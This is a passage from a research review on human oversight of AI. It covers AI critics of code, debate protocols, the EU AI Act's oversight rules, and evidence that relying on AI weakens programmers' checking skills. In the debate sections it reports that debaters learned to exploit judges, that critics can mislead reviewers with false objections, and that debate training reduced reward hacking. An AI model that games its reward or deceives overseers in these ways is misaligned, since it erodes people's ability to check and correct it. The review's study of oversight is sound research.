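People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but the people were overconfident. On exam questions where the participants' combined vote put about 99% confidence in an answer, that answer was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to question them. Unlike a real overseer, participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the AI.

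The results don't show whether weaker or stronger people gained more. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out the best one because that person beat the AI unaided.

People may also have done well without noticing any of the AI's errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to get an exam question right if they had exchanged more than one message with the AI about it. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest.

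By a rough calculation, this could be enough. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 57%, as the participants did alone. If that person accepts the AI's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the AI is right on 57% of those questions, they will score 75.6%, almost exactly what participants scored with the AI. The AI was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, so participants may also have done something cleverer. But if accepting the AI's answer in place of a guess is the main explanation, the benefit will shrink as models become able to answer the questions that only people can answer now.

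Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the first, 192 people answered questions that the model got right 75% of the time. Half had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In the second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

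### AI that criticises code

Another approach is to have an AI point out problems and let a person decide whether they are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to do this for code. OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it, even if they might otherwise have been unable to check. OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

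CriticGPT found more of the planted bugs than the programmers OpenAI paid to review code, even though the programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons.

CriticGPT also objected to things that were not wrong. When the programmers edited its critiques, they often deleted comments and seldom added any. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. People working without CriticGPT invented the fewest bugs but also found the fewest real ones.

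OpenAI also used CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem should lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers first rated flawless. Selection may explain some of the difference, since the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

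McAleese and colleagues did not report whether less skilled reviewers benefited more, but they noticed that reviewers sometimes missed bugs because they didn't know a particular Python library. A critic that can catch bugs involving that library would help these reviewers most, though they would also find it hardest to tell whether the critic was right.

Newer AI critics still have gaps in their knowledge. In a small test from *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, including a mistake in the rule for leap years. But AI reviewers from several companies were less consistent on bugs that were visible only to someone who knew the code's purpose. They found these bugs from never to always, depending on the bug and the model. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of code that converts neuroscience data. The correlation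 between two human evaluators was 0.61. The correlation between a human and an AI was about 0.25, rising to about 0.50 when the AI could see a correct solution.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the changes suggested by AI reviewers, a significantly lower share than for suggestions from people. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the code's length and complexity more than people's suggestions did. Some of the rejected changes may have been correct but not worth making.

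Even experts cannot always check an AI's criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. Several were impressed that the AI had read the researchers' code, which human reviewers rarely do. One thought an objection seemed correct but could not be sure because they had not read all of the code. Another checked an objection by asking Claude Code, a second AI.

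People also need to recognise what the evidence means. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised coding agents whose work contained silent defects, such as a fault in the rules for refunds. Rerunning the example they had been given, or asking the agent to check its own code, might not expose the fault. Some participants obtained evidence that exposed it but still failed to fix it. Participants recognised and corrected significantly more defects in the second round, but the increase in how often they obtained such evidence was not statistically significant.

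Direct comparisons of novices and experts are rare. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) had programmers fix bugs with or without AI. Novices with AI did clearly better than novices without it, while experienced programmers with AI did somewhat worse than those without it. Overall, participants without AI solved more tasks correctly. The paper suggests that programmers who know a language very well can still make good use of AI, because they have learned to recognise its false claims. This plausibly applies to using an AI critic too, but the participants were fixing bugs themselves, not judging whether an AI's objections were valid.

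### Debate

Someone who relies on a single AI adviser may have nobody to point out its mistakes. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Debate rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. For instance, one debater could point to the faulty line in a long program and explain why it fails, so the judge would not have to find it.

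In early experiments, debate often helped judges who could not see the text the debaters were quoting from, but it helped much less when judges could see everything the debaters saw. Debate may therefore have helped largely by pointing judges to relevant passages. Someone reviewing code can usually see the whole program, and the difficulty is in understanding it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test with people. The study recruited 507 people with no expertise in its topics, little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false. In the main debate condition, they then read three short rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead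 questioned a single AI that defended one statement, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Some of that rise may not be due to good arguments. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random changes of mind would tend to raise its accuracy. With about 90 people in the group, 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing. The result is more convincing when judges vote. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further.

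People who were less sure of their first answer gained about four percentage points more from debate than the others, but this difference could easily have been chance. The study did not test whether experts would have gained less, because none took part. Confidence after the debate was a useful guide to accuracy, since verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% of all verdicts.

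Debate was less reliable when AI models were the judges. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may have been chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky and colleagues ran the only one of these debate experiments to use code, and also used models as judges. A stronger model wrote a solution, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a version in which the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution, which defended it. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

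| Task | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on instructions |
| Code | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 |

On code, only the strongest judge gained from debate. But the two judges of logic puzzles gained at least as much, although they could solve few of the puzzles alone. A judge can therefore benefit from debate about work it could not have done. Elasky and colleagues found that, for debate to help, the critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct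 verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models. The experiments also suggest that a single verdict doesn't require a full debate. Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds changed almost nothing.

### When the helper misleads the judge

An assistant that is able to correct a judge's mistakes can also mislead the judge. In debate, one side always defends the wrong answer and has a strong incentive to do it well. A critic can invent a bug so plausible that the reviewer rejects good code. Recchia and colleagues review earlier experiments in which judges had a single adviser. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate because those advisers had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

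Supporters of debate reply that an equally capable opponent has every reason to expose a misleading argument, but the evidence that truth has an advantage is mixed. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all three judges on a panel were copies of the same model, judges in the minority who had been told the truth about the topic changed sides 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those who had been told a falsehood. When the panel used different models, those told a falsehood changed sides more often, which supports using a mixed jury.

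Training with debate may also help. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that models trained this way exploit errors in their reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. But in another recent experiment they cite, debaters learned to exploit the judge.

A better reply, at least for code, is that the judge can often test an objection, as the treasurer could with her second AI. A rater who is told that Program B gives wrong answers for lists of even length can run it on the list 1, 2, 3, 10. But if the objection is that a program will be hard to maintain, the rater has to trust the critic or know enough to judge it.

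The harm that false objections do depends on what the judgment is for. Suppose, as in the original worked example, that 20 of 100 programs are wrong, and that the novice would catch 4 of them alone and the expert 16. A critic objects to 16 of the wrong programs, including the novice's 4, and to 16 of the 80 correct ones. If the novice believes every objection, he catches 16 errors but also rejects 16 correct programs. The expert dismisses 12 of the false objections and catches 3 errors that the critic missed, so she catches 19 errors and rejects 4 correct programs. The critic helps the novice catch 12 more errors and the expert 3 more, but half of the programs the novice rejects are correct.

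A critic's false alarms could make it worse than no critic for someone who has to redo the rejected work. False alarms usually do less damage in training because, as Elasky and colleagues argue, failing to reward a good answer only misses a chance to reinforce it, while rewarding a bad one teaches the model to repeat it. A novice with a critic might therefore be an acceptable rater for training but still judge code poorly for his own use. But if the critic always objects to the same kind of good code, such as plain programs without comments, the model will learn to avoid writing it.

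### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act will require an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 will require the system's provider to design it so that these people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

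These rules are not yet in force, and lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas that include hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the delay did not change the human oversight duties for the listed areas.

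Writing code is not one of those areas, so the treasurer can use a coding agent without showing that she can check its work. A company that used AI to rank job applicants would need competent people to oversee the rankings, but Article 26 would not require it to have a competent programmer review the code. The Act also sets no minimum detection rate or other measure of competence. A professional qualification may not be enough, since the radiologists in Campagner and colleagues' data were qualified to read knee scans but were wrong more often than right when they overrode the AI.

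## Whether using AI weakens the skill needed to check it

Someone who is competent to oversee AI today may not be in five years. The backend programmer could let AI write all her database code and gradually forget what to look for in it. A beginner who delegates from the first day may never learn what to look for. Both would end up accepting faulty code. To show that people lose a skill, researchers have to test the same people before and after a period of using AI. To show that people fail to acquire one, they can compare learners with and without AI. Nearly all the evidence comes from the second kind of study.

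### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Shen did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, such as a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. All participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

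The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a difference of about 15 percentage points (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary gives a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and explain errors, and narrowest on questions about reading code. Debugging is the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI's work, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types.

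People without AI probably did better at debugging because they got more practice. They ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for people with AI, and more of their errors involved Trio itself. For example, if a programmer leaves out `await` before an instruction to pause, the program gives a warning and carries on without pausing. Someone who has had to work out why this happens is more likely to notice a missing `await` in code that an AI wrote.

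People with AI took about 23 minutes on average and people without it about 25, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The time limit may have hidden some of the time AI saved, since four people without AI didn't finish the second program, while everyone with AI did.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
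|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

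The twelve people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who sought explanations may already have known more about this kind of programming. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is an average of two people.

People who kept asking AI to fix or check their code scored lowest. The swimming club's treasurer could get a better script by doing the same with her second AI, but she would probably be no better at judging the next one.

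### What a single session can show

Participants took the quiz a few minutes after they finished programming, so Shen and Tamkin can't say whether the gap would have lasted, or whether people with AI would have caught up once they needed Trio for real work. Participants had little reason to learn Trio during the experiment, since they earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could.

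The experiment also cannot show that AI makes people lose a skill, because the participants had never used the library and so had no knowledge of it to lose. Shen and Tamkin still refer to an "erosion" of skills in their discussion, and *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites the result as evidence of skill erosion among software engineers.

The problem also affects experienced programmers. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had programmed for at least seven years, and they still had to learn Trio. At every level of experience, participants with AI scored lower on average than those without it.

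In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke notes that half of the people with AI spent time retyping its code by hand, which didn't improve their quiz scores. Excluding those people, he calculates, AI users were 25% faster than people without AI. He also argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much per task would need to complete a third more tasks in the same time to break even, but saving two minutes in 25 allows only about 9% more.

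A coding agent might save much more time than that, but might also teach its user much less per task. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less of the user, but they did not test this.

### Students who scored higher and remembered less

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar et al., 2026) describes a study at the University of New South Wales in which 55 computing students worked on three introductory exercises in C. Some students had ChatGPT, and the others had Google with its AI features switched off. Afterwards they answered ten questions about the exercises without looking at their code, then answered the same questions 48 hours later.

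| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the exercises | 89% | 69% |
| Recall score straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall score after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Students who accurately recalled a line of their code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Average time on the exercises (minutes) | 16.4 | 24.1 |

The gap in recall was about as wide immediately afterwards as it was two days later. This too was therefore a failure to acquire knowledge, since students with ChatGPT had learned less to begin with and did not forget it any faster.

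The students with ChatGPT had also spent about a third less time on the exercises. Bergh and colleagues cannot tell whether ChatGPT made each minute less instructive or whether students just had less time to learn. Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted its solution, while the other 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The study does not compare how much the two groups remembered.

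Part of the quiz tested memory of lines of code, which a reviewer doesn't need when the code is on the screen. The quiz also covered general concepts and unusual cases a program has to handle, which matter more for checking, but nobody in the study had to find a fault.

Students who learn with ChatGPT may remember less for reasons beyond spending less time on the work. In an experiment by Barcaui, 120 students learned about AI with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. According to ScienceAlert's *Study finds ChatGPT may help you learn faster but there's a catch*, those who had used ChatGPT averaged 5.75 out of 10, and the others averaged 6.85. PsyPost's *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* reports that the ChatGPT group had spent 3.2 hours on the work and the other group 5.8 hours, but that a gap in scores remained after Barcaui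 adjusted for this difference.

The longest-running evidence comes from a study of school homework covering 26,000 students in China (Zhang, *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, 2026). AI raised homework scores by 18%, but monthly exam scores fell by about 20% within six months (TechBriefly, *Students who relied on AI performed worse on later exams*, 2026). Students who rushed their homework accounted for around 80% of the loss. The study compared students who used AI with students who didn't, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between them.

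### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments have found no harm. The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* describes one in which 275 students did a programming task with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that gave only hints, or with neither. Both AI groups scored higher on the task than the group without AI, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the concepts.

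*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) even reports that AI helped students learn. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI, then took tests without AI. Access to AI raised their test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. When students wrote again without AI that week, their essays improved more if they had used AI to explain concepts.

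The purpose of the work may explain some of the disagreement. These undergraduates were trying to learn about a topic, while Shen and Tamkin's programmers were trying to finish quickly. Most programming at work is closer to the second situation.

The design of the tool matters too. *How Should I Use AI as a College Student?* summarises a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students with unrestricted GPT-4 did better on practice problems but worse once they no longer had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners using a purpose-built teaching system improved more in the short term than those using an ordinary assistant, though this shows only that one kind of AI teaches better than another.

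Programmers can also come to rely on an AI's explanations instead of reading the code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), most programmers used the explanations as a guide and checked them against the code, but about a quarter mostly stopped reading the code. One of them later felt they had missed vital information as a result.

Teachers can also use the AI's mistakes to teach. Pădurean and colleagues gave students deliberately faulty AI code, and many of the students said the main things they learned were debugging and understanding code. That is their own impression, but the exercise does give practice in the skills needed to check AI code.

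### Engineers at an AI company

Studies of students cannot show what happens to people who already have the skill. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. Staff may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the company was reporting on its own product and their answers were not anonymous, but they had less reason to exaggerate their worries.

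Many used Claude for work outside their specialities. One backend engineer built a complex user interface with it and said it did a far better job than the engineer could have done. The backend programmer thought the same of her checkout page, but the company's designers saw this engineer's interface and were surprised that a backend engineer had made it. This suggests the work also looked good to people who could judge it, although the engineer is the only source.

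Engineers tended to delegate work to Claude if it was easy to check, bored them, or would do little damage if it went wrong. They also delegated unfamiliar work if it seemed simple. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some preferred to use Claude in fields they knew, where they could check its output, while others used it mainly in unfamiliar ones. One engineer first used it to write SQL, a database language the engineer did not know, while still writing Python by hand, and only later trusted it with familiar work.

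A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior. Only someone with experience would have recognised the danger.

People need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision." One engineer worried less about being unable to write code than about being unable to use AI safely. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool, but now had to ask AI about things they once recalled instantly. Some engineers did certain tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

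Others were unconcerned. One said AI had sped up their learning by letting them test ideas faster. Another was sure their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if necessary.

These accounts are weak evidence about skill loss because Anthropic did not test anyone's skill. People may not notice the loss, because an expert who starts to see fewer errors cannot tell from that alone whether the AI has improved or she has become worse at spotting them.

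Researchers could test this by measuring how well experienced programmers find faults in code before and after a year of working with agents, and comparing them with programmers who worked without AI over the same period. The second group would probably be hard to recruit, since some developers in METR's research refused to give up AI for even half their tasks.

### When people delegate the checking as well

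Many users now ask AI to check its own work. *Programming by Chat* (2026) examined 11,579 coding sessions and found that developers often reported only that something was "still not working" and left the assistant to find the cause. They also asked the assistant to explain the code, review it, and test it. This saves them from reading large amounts of code, but they also lose much of the practice that would teach them to judge code themselves.

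In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students who had lost track of their code came to depend more on AI to repair it. When asked about verification, one student described consulting another AI model. Switching models sometimes solved the problem, but the students still did not understand their code.

Some people may never get the chance to learn on the job. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites payroll data showing that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its late-2022 peak. The fall began around the time ChatGPT appeared, but the timing alone does not show how much of it AI caused. The review warns that companies that stop hiring juniors will have no senior developers in five to ten years. Juniors who do have jobs may also learn differently. A senior engineer at Anthropic regretted that juniors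 asked fewer questions, but believed that they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

### Which skills are still worth keeping

Programmers have given up skills before without much harm. One of Anthropic's engineers was glad to have learned to build linked lists, a basic way of storing data, but equally glad that modern languages now handle them. Another pointed out that most engineers no longer understand in depth how programs use memory. They can usually manage without it because the software that handles memory is very reliable. AI-written code is not yet reliable enough to go unchecked.

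Checking code does not require every skill that writing it does. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering a language's exact syntax to matter less, and they left code writing out of their quiz. Understanding concepts and diagnosing faults are harder to do without, unless the user can test the code against known answers, as the treasurer did for her fees.

Better AI could also make up for weaker checking. The share of outputs with undetected errors is (1 − a)(1 − d). If the expert in the original worked example went from catching 80% of errors to catching 20%, she would miss four times as large a share of them. The AI's error rate would then have to fall from 20% to 5% for her to accept no more errors than before. Even that might not be enough if the remaining errors were mostly ones that take skill to notice.
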